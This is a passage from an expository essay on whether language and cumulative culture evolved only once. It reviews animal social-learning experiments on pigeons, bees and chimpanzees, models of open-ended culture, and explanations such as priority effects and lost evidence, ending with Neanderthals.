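Even if Merge came from a single mutation, its origin may not have been a fluke. Bolhuis and colleagues suppose that nearly everything else language needs was in place long before humans appeared, and that adding Merge was a relatively minor change. A particular one-letter change to DNA arises in roughly one in 100 million copies per generation. In a population of 10,000, with two copies of the genome each, it would arise about once every 5,000 generations. Many of these mutations would die out by chance, but over millions of years, and in many species that already had the other traits language needs, such a small and useful change should have spread more than once. If Merge did come from one mutation and appeared only once, then either the mutation was a much rarer kind or those other traits were less widespread than Bolhuis and colleagues think.

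If recursion came from several smaller changes, how easily it could evolve again depends on whether each change was useful by itself. If each was, natural selection could produce some of them in other lineages, and researchers should expect to find partial versions of the ability in living animals. If later changes were useful only after particular earlier ones, as with the citrate-eating bacteria, the whole series could be very hard to repeat even though no single step was improbable.

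In Lind and Jon-And's account, how likely accurate memory for order is to evolve depends on how an animal lives. A short-lived animal would gain little from tracking long sequences of events, just as it would gain little from long sequences of actions. Such a memory should therefore be more likely to evolve in apes, elephants or whales than in flycatchers. Lind and Jon-And also list cumulative culture among the things that make long sequences of behaviour easier to learn, so the way people pass on skills may have helped to make such a memory useful.

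## Is cumulative culture found only in humans?

Long sequences of actions are very hard to discover by trial and error. People can carry out many of them mostly because they learned them from others, who had also learned them from someone else and sometimes improved them. This is cumulative culture, which is socially transmitted behaviour that improves or grows more complex over successive learners or generations.

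Culture in a broader sense is common. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025) defines it as behaviour typical of a group that depends on learning from others, and reports evidence of it in all the main groups of vertebrates and, at least in the laboratory, in insects. But in the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that only humans build on what they have learned. He compared human culture to a ratchet, a toothed device that turns only one way, in that a useful change stays in place until someone adds another.

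If Tomasello was right, cumulative culture is a second trait that evolved only once, and an important one. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, pointed out that people with the same kind of brain live in the Kalahari desert, on the Arctic tundra and in the forests of Paraguay. They can live in such different places because each group inherits the tools and knowledge it needs to survive there.

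### What counts as cumulative

Researchers have used the term in so many ways that some disagreements about animals are really about definitions. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the definitions and found four core criteria:

1. An individual or group invents a behaviour or changes an existing one.
2. Others acquire it by social learning.
3. It improves performance, for example by making a route shorter or a blade sharper.
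4. These steps repeat, so that one improvement follows another.

Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but this tradition fails the fourth criterion because no meerkat develops it further. Fashions in first names fail the third because the new names are no better than the old ones.

Mesoudi and Thornton also list five extended criteria, which human culture often meets:

- Later steps depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic.
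- One tradition branches into several, such as the bow and the spear-thrower as two ways of launching a projectile.
- People combine separate traditions, as most new patents do.
- An invention takes on a new function. Shipbuilders, for instance, hung rudders on iron hinges that builders had first used for the doors of castles and cathedrals.
- An invention creates new needs, as cars did for rubber tyres.

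They found examples of all five in humans and of none in any other species.

Many researchers add a stricter test from Boyd and Richerson: the behaviour must be one that "no single human individual could invent on their own". According to *Cumulative culture in nonhumans*, an earlier review by Dean and colleagues applied a version of this test to a range of species, mostly primates, and none passed. Mesoudi and Thornton treat this test as a consequence of the extended criteria rather than a criterion itself. They also point out that nobody can run it as an experiment on people, since it would mean leaving someone alone for a lifetime without culture. Researchers can come closer with animals by giving them a device unlike anything they have met before.

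### Pigeons that shorten each other's routes

In 2018 Mesoudi and Thornton knew of only two studies in which animals had met all four core criteria for cumulative culture, one on zebra finch songs and one on homing pigeon flights. A pigeon released repeatedly from the same place settles on its own route home and sticks to it, even if it isn't the shortest.

Sasaki and Biro (2017), in *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, released pigeons 8.6 km from their loft near Oxford. In each of ten chains, one bird first flew home alone 12 times. It then made 12 flights with a newcomer, another newcomer replaced it for the next 12, and so on for five "generations". For comparison, ten lone birds and ten fixed pairs each made the same total of 60 flights.

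The lone birds and fixed pairs stopped improving after about 13 flights, but the chains kept improving. Between the end of the first generation and the end of the fifth, the chains shortened their routes by 1.2 km, while the lone birds shortened theirs by 0.05 km and the fixed pairs lengthened theirs by 0.04 km. Routes were also more alike within a chain than between chains for up to three generations, which suggests that each bird passed on part of its route to the next. Only eight chains and six fixed pairs were left in the final comparison.

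Sasaki and Biro note that the routes became more efficient without becoming more complex, and that the task had an end point, because no route is shorter than a straight line. A single pigeon could in principle have flown that line, so the experiment doesn't meet the stricter test.

### Accumulation from four simple rules

Sasaki and Biro suggested that the pigeons pooled their information, judged how well each flight had gone, and dropped changes that made the route worse. Dalmaijer (2024), in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, tested whether something much simpler would do. The artificial navigators in this computer simulation chose each new heading by averaging four directions:

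next heading = weighted average of (direction of home, direction that keeps it with its partner, direction of the next remembered landmark, current heading).

Each direction included some random error, and the navigators' memory for landmarks became more precise over the first few journeys. They could not judge a route, and they could communicate only by staying close to each other.

They still reproduced the pattern seen in the pigeons. Dalmaijer measured efficiency as the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled, so a straight route scores 1. With the settings that gave the largest gains, efficiency rose by an average of 0.091 per generation when newcomers replaced experienced navigators. It hardly changed between generations for lone navigators or fixed pairs.

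Suppose an experienced navigator remembers a route that bulges to the east of the straight line home. A newcomer has no remembered route, so its errors scatter around the true direction of home. It therefore strays from the old route towards home more often than away from it. Because the two stay close together, they fly a slightly straighter route, which the newcomer memorises. In the next generation, that newcomer is the experienced partner, and another newcomer straightens the route a little more. If the pair never changes, both navigators soon remember much the same route, so neither corrects the other.

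Dalmaijer then replaced the four directions with random noise, one at a time. The gains across generations nearly disappeared when the noise replaced the sense of where home was, the attraction to a partner or the memory for landmarks. When it replaced the tendency to keep to the current heading, the routes became much longer but the gains remained.

The model produced the best final routes when memory had very little weight. With those settings, fixed pairs did almost as well as the chains, scoring 0.875 against 0.884. Replacing navigators made a large difference when they relied heavily on memory. So accumulation in this model largely consists of newcomers correcting bad habits that experienced navigators would otherwise keep.

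The simulation shows that such rules could produce the pigeons' improvement, but not that pigeons follow them. Dalmaijer fitted the model to real flights, found that the weights differed from those that gave the simulated navigators their largest gains, and concluded that the birds' behaviour is more complex than the model.

In *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026) combined the routes that lone pigeons had settled on into artificial chains under seven possible strategies. In the simplest, each pair flew the average of its two members' routes. In others, the birds recognised which partner was more experienced or which route was shorter. All seven strategies produced improvement over the generations, but only simple averaging matched both the efficiency of the real pairs and the roughly equal influence of experienced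 and new birds. The team judged influence indirectly, by which bird flew in front.

Averaging soon reaches a limit. Suppose that each bird's own route has a random error with a variance of 1, independent of the other birds' errors. If the inherited route has an error variance of *v* and the pair flies halfway between it and the newcomer's route, then

new variance = (*v* + 1) / 4.

The variance starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, 0.375, 0.344 and 0.336 over the next four generations. It can never fall below one third, the variance three birds would get by averaging their routes once. The real chains did worse. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that five birds in succession performed only slightly better than a flock of two.

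These results weaken the claim that accumulation needs special cognition, such as teaching or very accurate imitation. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that the pigeons' improvement counts as cumulative culture, because they found no sign that the birds evaluated their routes. But Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria require only that performance improves, whether or not the learner notices. Researchers can either tighten the criteria or accept that very simple animals can meet them. Either way, improvement over generations is not enough to distinguish human culture.

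This doesn't show that the same four rules could produce human culture. Averaging helps only when errors scatter around the right answer, as they do when every bird has a rough sense of where home is. People could not, for example, have invented the bow by averaging the spears they already had.

### Skills that no animal found alone

Two experiments published in March 2024 came closer to the stricter test. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), bumblebees had to open a box with a rotating lid. A bee first had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid and uncover a drop of sugar solution.

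Three colonies had access to closed boxes without a demonstrator, two for 36 hours over 12 days and one for 72 hours over 24 days, and no bee opened a box. The failure is informative because in an earlier study, 13 bees from two colonies had learned to open a one-step box without a demonstrator. Bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, so most would never have 24 days to solve the problem.

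The team then paired 15 untrained bees with trained demonstrators for 30 to 40 sessions. Five learned to open the box, although they had spent at most about 13 hours with it and had never been rewarded for pushing the blue tab. All five had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes succeeded. With so few bees, chance alone would put all five learners in the first group about one time in 12, but the difference makes sense. A bee walking close behind a squeezing demonstrator makes nearly the same movement and reaches the sugar straight afterwards, so it may learn by ordinary association, without any ability to imitate.

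van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. Their device worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball in, and let the drawer slide back to release some peanuts. Each group had the device and plenty of balls for three months, and no chimpanzee solved it. The devices then stayed in the enclosures for another eight months under looser supervision, and caretakers never found a ball inside.

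The researchers then trained one adult female from each group, out of sight of the others, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill. Each had been nearby for at least nine successful attempts, and chimpanzees that had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. In a statistical analysis of who had watched whom, social transmission accounted for at least 18.5 percent of the learning, and possibly all of it.

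The two phases differed in more than the presence of a demonstrator. In the second, the team attached the device to the mesh of the chimpanzees' indoor building, and an experimenter placed the peanuts by hand. These changes could have made the task more attractive, but they would not explain why learning depended on how much each animal had watched.

Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Tomasello argue that apes do not copy techniques. In their theory, each ape reinvents behaviours within a "zone of latent solutions" that any member of the species could reach alone, and seeing others at work only draws its attention to the right place or object. The vending-machine skill appears to lie outside that zone. However, van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the chimpanzees copied the actions or learned only which objects mattered and where to use them.

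In both experiments, humans devised the solution and trained the first demonstrators. The bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Neither experiment tested whether the animals would improve the technique or pass it down several generations. Three of the bee demonstrators had begun as observers, but they were also trained before they demonstrated.

Older evidence suggests that chimpanzees can pass on a skill too complex for one animal to discover alone. Whiten and Rutz describe an experiment in which chimpanzees learned two-step ways of opening an artificial fruit that no untrained chimpanzee had managed to open. Each technique spread through the group where researchers had introduced it, then to a second group and a third. Bridges and colleagues describe their bees as the first non-human animals known to learn such a skill, but there is a good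 case that these chimpanzees did so earlier.

No experiment has yet shown animals both improving a behaviour over generations and learning something they had not found for themselves, as humans do in cumulative culture. The pigeons improved their routes over generations, but towards a route that one bird could have found. The bees and chimpanzees learned a solution that none of them had found, without having to build it up in steps. Mesoudi and Thornton mention a three-stage puzzle that gave better food at each stage. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys failed to reach the higher stages by building on what they had already learned.

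Some wild traditions may combine the two. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade, macaques were dipping them in the sea between bites, perhaps for the flavour, and by the 1980s some were digging pools where others could not steal the food. The leaf tools of New Caledonian crows come in several designs that seem to have a common origin. These records show traditions changing over time, but nobody has ruled out that a single macaque or crow could have invented the latest version alone.

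### Open-endedness instead of accumulation

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. They consider seven other differences, including the routes by which culture passes between individuals and the fact that people do not generate new ideas at random. They single out the range of things human culture can produce. Open-endedness is the capacity of a cultural system to keep producing new kinds of things without reaching a limit.

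Morgan and Feldman compare human culture with animal culture and with two forms of biological inheritance, epigenetic inheritance and parental effects. In epigenetic inheritance, parents pass on chemical marks that change how active their genes are without changing the DNA sequence. Parental effects are other ways a parent influences its young, as when a mother's diet affects the size of her offspring. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?*, Morgan explains that both can be stable and accumulate over generations, but that they eventually run into constraints and stop accumulating. Epigenetic marks can only adjust genes that already exist, which limits the number of useful changes they can make.

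Morgan places animal cultures in the same category. For example, humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex. But Dalmaijer cites work by Allen and colleagues in which "cultural revolutions" made the songs simpler again. Morgan's other main example, a fungus that leafcutter ant queens have carried from nest to nest for millions of years, fits less well because the fungus has changed genetically, which doesn't require the ants to learn anything new.

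Morgan and Feldman explain the difference by suggesting that animals may be unable to imagine long sequences or subgoals. Morgan gives the example of making breakfast, in which fetching the pots, cooking and serving are each a goal with its own steps in a fixed order. Their explanation is close to Lind and Jon-And's view that animals lack an accurate memory for sequences, and it faces the same objections. This hypothesis about why human culture is open-ended could be wrong even if their description of the difference is right.

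In *Cumulative Culture*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Derex (2026) agrees that the animal cases typically lack sustained increases in complexity, and suggests that open-ended culture may depend on creating new goals, reasoning by analogy and compositionality. Derex made a similar distinction earlier, in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, between improving the use of phenomena a culture already exploits and exploiting new ones. Making an arrow fly straighter is the first kind of change, and the pigeons, which only improved a route, made no other kind. Discovering that heat hardens clay is the second kind, and it makes possible things that no amount of work on arrows would produce.

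The proposal is hard to confirm because no observation can show that a culture will never reach a ceiling. The evidence shows only that human culture has not reached one yet, and researchers have followed most animal traditions for a few decades at most. Still, the gap between human and animal culture is very large, and it would take a good deal of undiscovered animal culture to close it.

### A model of how rarely growth takes off

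Most models of cultural growth assume that a society always has a use for new inventions. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, dropped this assumption. They represented a society's culture as one string of 0s and 1s and its problems and goals as another. The better the two strings match, the more resources the society has, and it spends these resources on trying out changes to either string. If *c* is the length of the culture string, *s* the length of the problem string and *E* how well they match on a scale from 0 to 1, then

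resources = *s* × *E* − *c* × (1 − *E*).

A society with two strings of length 100 that match at 0.8 has a surplus of 80 − 20 = 60 units. At 0.5 it has no surplus, and below that it draws on its reserves. With longer strings, which represent a more complex culture, a society gains more from a good match and loses more from a bad one.

The societies started with strings of length two, and about 98 percent of all runs ended when a society ran out of resources. When changes were mostly random, a society's culture gradually stopped fitting its problems, and the society soon collapsed. When societies accepted almost nothing but improvements, many got stuck with a simple culture that suited a few simple problems, much as a pigeon has nothing left to learn once it flies straight home. Culture grew without limit only when there was strong selection for improvements, enough random change to disrupt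 a culture that already suited its problems, and new problems as well as new solutions. Even then, only some runs with the same settings produced such growth.

Winters and Charbonneau call open-ended growth extremely rare and historically contingent, which is true of their model. But the 98 percent is not an estimate of the odds for real cultures, because it pools settings chosen to cover the whole range from almost pure chance to almost pure selection, and nobody knows which of them resemble an actual society. The more useful result is that a population could be good at solving problems and passing on solutions and still never develop an open-ended culture. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a related suggestion by Denton and colleagues that several separate barriers hinder accumulation.

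### When did human culture become cumulative?

The answer depends on the criterion. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) covers the last 3.3 million years of the human lineage and describes new culture as arising when people chain elements together, recombine them or put them to new uses. A modest improvement in stone tools, passed on and improved again, would meet the core criteria. The stricter test requires a tool whose manufacture is too long or too obscure for one person to work out, which archaeologists can only estimate. Evidence of open-endedness would have to come from a long record in which new kinds of things kept appearing, because no single tool could show it.

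These criteria could give very different dates, and no single date is settled. A long gap between the earliest accumulation and the start of open-ended growth would support Morgan and Feldman, because it would mean that human ancestors had cumulative culture long before it became unusual. It would also make the origin of human culture look more like a series of events than a single one.

### Which description is still unique?

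If cumulative culture means improvement through social learning over generations, it is not a one-off innovation. Pigeons show it under the core criteria, and the simulations suggest that many other animals that travel together and remember their routes could too. If the bee and chimpanzee results hold, humans are also not the only animals that can learn from others what they could not discover alone. Bees and chimpanzees are very distantly related, so this ability either evolved more than once or comes from simple forms of learning that are very old.

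Two narrower claims still hold. Humans are the only species known to have built up, over generations and without outside help, skills that no individual could have invented. They are also the only species whose culture is known to keep producing new kinds of things. The first claim is easier to overturn, since one good experiment with chimpanzees or crows could do it. The second trait, open-endedness, is the better candidate for an innovation that arose only once. It is also easier to argue that human-like minds depend on it, because science, writing and most technology would be impossible without it.

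Cumulative culture may not be a separate innovation from language. Researchers have proposed handling subgoals, combining meanings and remembering long sequences as the basis of language, and Morgan, Feldman and Derex propose the same kinds of ability as the basis of open-ended culture. Language also lets people pass on instructions that nobody could work out by watching. If the two share a cause, or if one led to the other, counting them as two independent strokes of luck would count some of the same luck twice.

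## What besides improbability can make a trait appear only once?

The argument from a single origin assumes that language arose only once because it was unlikely to arise at all. But a trait can be likely to evolve and still appear only once. The biochemist Christian de Duve (2005), in the *General Introduction* to his book *Singularities*, distinguished seven possible explanations for a one-off innovation. (He called such an innovation a "singularity", which has nothing to do with the technological singularity.) Wilbrecht (2006), in *Cosmic Chemistry and the Origin of Life*, summarises them in his order, from most to least probable:

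1. Deterministic necessity: physics and chemistry allowed no other outcome.
2. Selective bottleneck: several versions existed, and natural selection left only one.
3. Internal constraint: the structure of genomes or bodies narrowed the options until one remained.
4. Pseudo-bottleneck: several lineages had the trait, and all but one happened to die out.
5. Frozen accident: chance picked one of several equally likely options, and life could not go back.
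6. Fantastic stroke of luck: the event was so improbable that it could happen only once.
7. Intelligent design, which de Duve mentioned only to dispute that it is science.

De Duve was mainly interested in features that all living things share, such as the way cells make proteins, and in why life has one version of each and not several. Some of his explanations are little help with language, because there we need to explain why other lineages have no version at all. If physics and chemistry had made language necessary, for example, crows and dolphins should have it too.

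Four explanations are more promising for language and cumulative culture. Evidence of other origins may have disappeared, the first lineage may have blocked later ones, it may have destroyed the conditions a second origin would need, or those conditions may have appeared only recently.

### Lost evidence

In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that biologists thought were unique with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The unique ones included the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, most of them are more than half a billion years old, though language is not. The repeated innovations tend to be younger. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* reports that Vermeij attributed this pattern to gaps in the fossil record, which make older repeated origins harder to detect.

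Daniel Mills and colleagues, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, describe two ways a trait that evolved more than once can appear to have evolved only once. One is that small groups with the trait die out. Vermeij looked at groups that had independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently, such as the shell tooth that some marine snails use in hunting. Of the groups with a fossil record, between half and three quarters had five species or fewer, so they could easily disappear without leaving a living descendant or a recognisable fossil. The other way is that two closely related lineages evolve the same trait, and so many DNA changes then build up in both that geneticists can no longer tell the lineages apart.

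An amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how easily a second origin could go unnoticed. Plants and algae capture light in plastids, structures inside their cells that descend from bacteria. An ancestor of theirs took in those bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists widely treated this as a unique event. But *Paulinella* acquired light-capturing bacteria separately, only 90 to 140 million years ago, and some researchers now count them as early-stage plastids. Biologists know of more than 500,000 species of land plants but only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. Mills and colleagues argue that if these amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise their fossils as evidence of a second origin.

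In 1986, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler argued that a trait that depends on many genes is unlikely to vanish from a lineage without leaving traces in its descendants. Such traces could reveal a trait that a surviving lineage has lost, but they don't help when the whole lineage has died out, which is the case that worried Vermeij.

Vermeij's later work suggests that the age pattern may be partly real. He and Tracy Thomson catalogued 96 new traits that molluscs evolved over 540 million years. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined* reports that 46 of them appeared in the first 96 million years, about one every 2 million years, and the other 50 over the next 444 million, about one every 9 million. Gaps in the fossil record should hide early traits more than late ones, so they cannot easily explain this early burst. Vermeij now describes the earliest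 events in a history as unique and later ones as repetitions. If that is true more generally, some ancient innovations that look unique may really have evolved only once.

Age cannot explain why language looks unique, since the human line split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos fairly recently. But even a recent trait can leave little evidence. Speech and signing do not fossilise, and the human branch, with only one surviving species, is the sort of small group that Vermeij had in mind. Another hominin, meaning a member of the human branch after that split, could have evolved language separately and died out. Its bones and stone tools might look much the same whether it had language or not.

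Mills and colleagues also point out that palaeontologists have hardly considered whether some earlier species built an industrial civilisation, whose traces might by now be missing or hard to recognise. This is possible, but the traces of almost any behaviour could be lost or overlooked in a similar way. That is a reason to be less confident in the count of origins, but not a reason to think that language evolved a second time.

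Lost evidence would be a stronger explanation if archaeologists found an extinct hominin, outside our own ancestry, whose skills had become too complex to pass on without language. Cumulative culture should be easier to detect than language because stone tools survive, but only in lineages that worked in stone. New Caledonian crows cut tools from leaves, and if a bird had developed a much richer tradition of leaf tools 10 million years ago, probably no sign of it would remain.

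### How the first users of light could shut out newcomers

A priority effect occurs when the first lineage to acquire a trait prevents later origins by taking up the opportunity. Charles Darwin used this idea to explain why life does not keep starting afresh. He wrote that any simple living matter that formed today would be "instantly devoured or absorbed". Vermeij applied similar reasoning to the genetic code. Early organisms readily swapped genes, so once they shared one code, a different code could not spread.

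*Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) explains in detail how a priority effect could operate. Phototrophy, the ability to use light for energy, first appeared at least 3.5 billion years ago and is known to have evolved exactly twice. One system uses chlorophyll, as plants do, and the other uses retinal, a pigment also found in the human eye.

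A retinal system is a single small protein with one pigment molecule. Each time it absorbs a photon, or particle of light, it pumps one proton across a membrane, and the cell uses the resulting charge for energy. A chlorophyll system typically pumps two to four protons per photon, but its core is more than five times as heavy and contains at least eight pigment and helper molecules. Most chlorophyll systems also have antennas that gather more light.

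In the simpler version of the team's calculation, the energy a system provides for each unit of protein is

energy per unit of protein = *V* × *L* / (*K* + *L*),

where *L* is the light intensity, *V* is the system's maximum output and *K* is the light intensity at which it reaches half that maximum. Retinal systems have a high *V*, because the protein is so small, and also a high *K*, because a single pigment molecule catches few photons. Chlorophyll systems have a low *V* and a low *K*.

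Suppose, using invented numbers, that the retinal system has *V* = 10 and *K* = 1,000, the chlorophyll system has *V* = 2 and *K* = 50, and a crude new system has *V* = 3 and *K* = 500.

| Light intensity | Retinal system | Chlorophyll system | Crude newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 188 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The chlorophyll system does best in dim light and the retinal system in bright light. Wherever a third system that evolved later lives, at least one of these two outperforms it.

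The full model also included the size of the antennas, damage from light and the replacement of damaged protein. Using values mostly from published measurements, the team calculated the best antenna size for each system at 1,000 light levels. In the model, the two systems performed equally well at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, less than a tenth of full sunlight. This is close to the light level above which retinal is unusually common in the ocean and chlorophyll unusually scarce. Some bacteria and algae carry both systems and use them under different conditions, which also suggests that neither system can do both jobs well.

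Burnetti and colleagues conclude that a new form of phototrophy would lose out before natural selection had time to improve it. They infer this from the performance of the two existing systems, because the model did not simulate a third one. A mature third system that worked best in medium light might beat both. With *V* = 5 and *K* = 200 in the example above, it would score 2.4 at a light intensity of 188. But it would have to start out crude and survive long enough to improve that much.

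The same reasoning seems to imply that whichever system came first should have prevented the second. The team argues that retinal probably came first but left one opportunity open. Retinal systems cannot power the conversion of carbon dioxide into living matter, but chlorophyll systems can. Even a poor early chlorophyll system therefore had this advantage, and it had time to improve. The team predicts that life on any planet will have at most two well-developed forms of phototrophy, and only one if the first form can both supply energy and fix carbon.

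The model explains well why a third form of phototrophy has not appeared, even if phototrophy is easy to evolve. It does not show that phototrophy is easy to evolve, because the two established systems would shut out new ones either way.

### Could humans have prevented a second origin of language?

A priority effect can begin only after a trait first evolves. Phototrophs have had more than 3 billion years to shut out newcomers. But even if language is a million years old, animals had already existed for more than 500 million years without evolving it, as far as anyone knows. Competition with humans cannot explain why language did not evolve then.

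A priority effect also requires the lineages to compete for the same thing. All phototrophs need light, but much of the benefit of language comes from cooperation within a group. Dolphins could use language to coordinate a hunt or teach their young even though humans already have it. A priority effect is more plausible among close relatives that needed the same food and territory, such as other hominins.

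Geography provides a rough check on whether competition from humans was the main thing that kept other species from evolving language. People reached Australia and the Americas only within the last 65,000 years or so, whereas hominins lived in Africa for millions of years. Animals in Australia and the Americas therefore had far longer to evolve language without that competition than animals in Africa had, but there is no sign that any of them did.

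A priority effect could matter more for open-ended culture from now on than it did in the past. Culture has let people spread into nearly every habitat on land. A chimpanzee population that was slowly building up new skills would need its forest to survive for thousands of years, and that now depends largely on people. The best evidence for a priority effect would be a lineage that was accumulating skills before modern humans arrived and declined afterwards, in a place where changes in climate could not explain the decline.

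Something like a priority effect also occurs within human communities, because children normally learn the language around them and have no reason to create another. Deaf children's homesign, and the new sign languages that Arnon and colleagues also cite, suggest that existing languages may hide how readily people would create new ones. But their creators already have human brains, so these cases show that languages can arise repeatedly, not that the capacity for language can.

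### Destroying the conditions for a second origin

Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, use the phrase "pulling up the ladder" for an innovation that was likely to happen but whose results destroyed the conditions it needed. The origin of life may be an example. Life began when the atmosphere contained almost no oxygen, and it probably could not have begun otherwise. Photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air. Living things could adapt to the oxygen, but it would prevent life from starting again in the open.

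Unlike a priority effect, this would persist after the first lineage disappeared. If every phototroph died tomorrow, a crude new form of phototrophy would have no competitors. But if every living thing died, the oxygen would remain for a long time, and life could not simply start again.

Bains and Schulze-Makuch use their phrase for both situations. For instance, they suggest that once an early animal had become a mobile predator, no plant-like organism could take over that role. They argue that without animals, other complex organisms such as plants could eventually have evolved muscles and brains, though they accept that this will not convince everyone. The predator's success would count here as a priority effect, because removing the predators would give other organisms the opportunity again.

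The existence of other hominins is the condition for language that humans are most likely to have destroyed. Mills and colleagues raise the possibility that human-like intelligence evolved several times among hominins, or even among primates generally, and that humans then drove the other lineages to extinction. If language can evolve only in an ape that already makes tools and cooperates in large groups, those lineages were the best starting points for another origin. Without them, language would have to evolve again from something like a chimpanzee, even if humans disappeared too.

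To support this explanation, researchers would need evidence that other hominins had many of the abilities language requires and that humans caused their extinction. Like a priority effect, these extinctions could explain only why language did not evolve again after humans had it.

The case is weaker for cumulative culture. People have used up much of the easily reached coal and metal ore, so a later species might find it harder to build an industrial economy. But it would still have wood, bone and stone, and other animals to learn from, which is all that human ancestors had when their culture began to accumulate.

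### When the opportunity opens late

A trait may also have appeared only once because it could not have appeared much earlier. Mills and colleagues argue that major innovations became possible only after changes in the Earth's environment, particularly the rise of oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere long term. The atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 percent of its history. Mills and colleagues offer this as an alternative to the physicist Brandon Carter's argument that humans appeared so late because their evolution was improbable.

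However, a late opening can explain a single origin only if the first lineage quickly shuts out the others or too little time has passed for a second origin. When an environmental barrier disappears, biologists generally expect the trait to evolve at around the same time in several lineages that were already prepared for it. Bains and Schulze-Makuch similarly expect an innovation of this type to occur every time its preconditions are met.

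Suppose that ten lineages were ready to evolve language when the opportunity opened, and that each would take 50 million years on average, with the same chance of success every year. The first origin would come after about 5 million years on average. The chance that any of the other nine lineages would evolve language within the next million years would be only about one in six. At the end of that time, language would probably have appeared only once, even though the other lineages were on course to evolve it.

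A lack of oxygen cannot explain why language evolved so recently, because there has been enough oxygen for about 400 million years. Oxygen probably reached the level needed for open fires, about 88 percent of today's, at around the same time. If language depended on something that appeared late, it was more likely the right ancestors, perhaps long-lived, social animals with large brains and good control of their voices or hands. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* attributes the lower odds of convergence between distant relatives partly to their different starting points. Only a few lineages, all of them recent, may therefore have ever been in a position to evolve language.

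But this leaves open how likely those ancestors were. If the right kind of ape was a fluke, so was language, even if it was almost certain to evolve once those apes existed. Mills and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own account, which only moves the improbability from biology to geology if the rise of oxygen was itself improbable.

The environment could have been unusual as well as recent. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't Evolution Made Another Platypus?* mentions the idea that one-off species live in unique environments. To apply this idea to language, researchers would have to identify a set of conditions that human ancestors faced and other clever, social animals did not, and show that those conditions favoured language.

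The idea that language became possible only recently would be easier to believe if several lineages had recently acquired more of the parts of language, all after the same change. Mills and colleagues propose testing such ideas by establishing what an innovation requires and then finding out when those requirements were first met. Nobody can yet do this for language, because researchers disagree about what it requires.

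The explanation works better for open-ended culture. If open-ended culture depends on language, it could evolve only after language appeared, and only in the one lineage that had it, so its single origin would need no further explanation. A single clear case of open-ended culture in a species without language would refute this account.

### Neanderthals as a test case

Neanderthals are the best candidates for a hidden second origin of language. Arnon and colleagues report that Neanderthals and Denisovans last shared an ancestor with modern humans about 600,000 years ago. Neanderthals survived until a few tens of thousands of years ago and overlapped with modern humans at sites across Eurasia. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction. If they did, and Neanderthals had language, modern humans eliminated the only other species with language that anyone might have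 met.

But a second talking species is not necessarily a second origin. It also matters whether the shared ancestor already had language.

| Did the shared ancestor have language? | Did Neanderthals have it? | Number of independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One, inherited by both |
| Yes | No | One, later lost by Neanderthals |
| No | No | One, in the modern human line |
| No | Yes | Two, unless Neanderthals got it from modern humans |

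Only the last combination would hide a second origin, and even then contact could make the origins harder to count. Neanderthals and modern humans interbred, so genes that helped with language could have passed between them. Whether Neanderthals died out because of competition with modern humans or a changing climate affects how the second case was lost, but not the number of origins.

The genetic evidence points towards humans and Neanderthals inheriting at least some parts of language from a common ancestor. Neanderthals had both human changes to the FOXP2 protein, and the DNA regions that Casten and colleagues linked to differences in language ability had also changed before the two lines separated. Arnon and colleagues allow that modern language could be recent even if its parts are old.

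Bolhuis and colleagues argue that language appeared suddenly, with Merge arising within roughly the last 200,000 years. If they are right, the shared ancestor of humans and Neanderthals did not have Merge, and Neanderthals either lacked full language or evolved it independently. If language is ancient instead, any Neanderthal language probably had the same origin as ours.

A middle possibility is that the shared ancestor had most of the parts and each line completed the system separately. Full language would then have two origins, but they would be far from fully independent. This would suggest that the last steps were fairly easy for a hominin that had got that far. We would learn much less about the chances of getting to language from an early ape, and almost nothing about the chances from the first animals.

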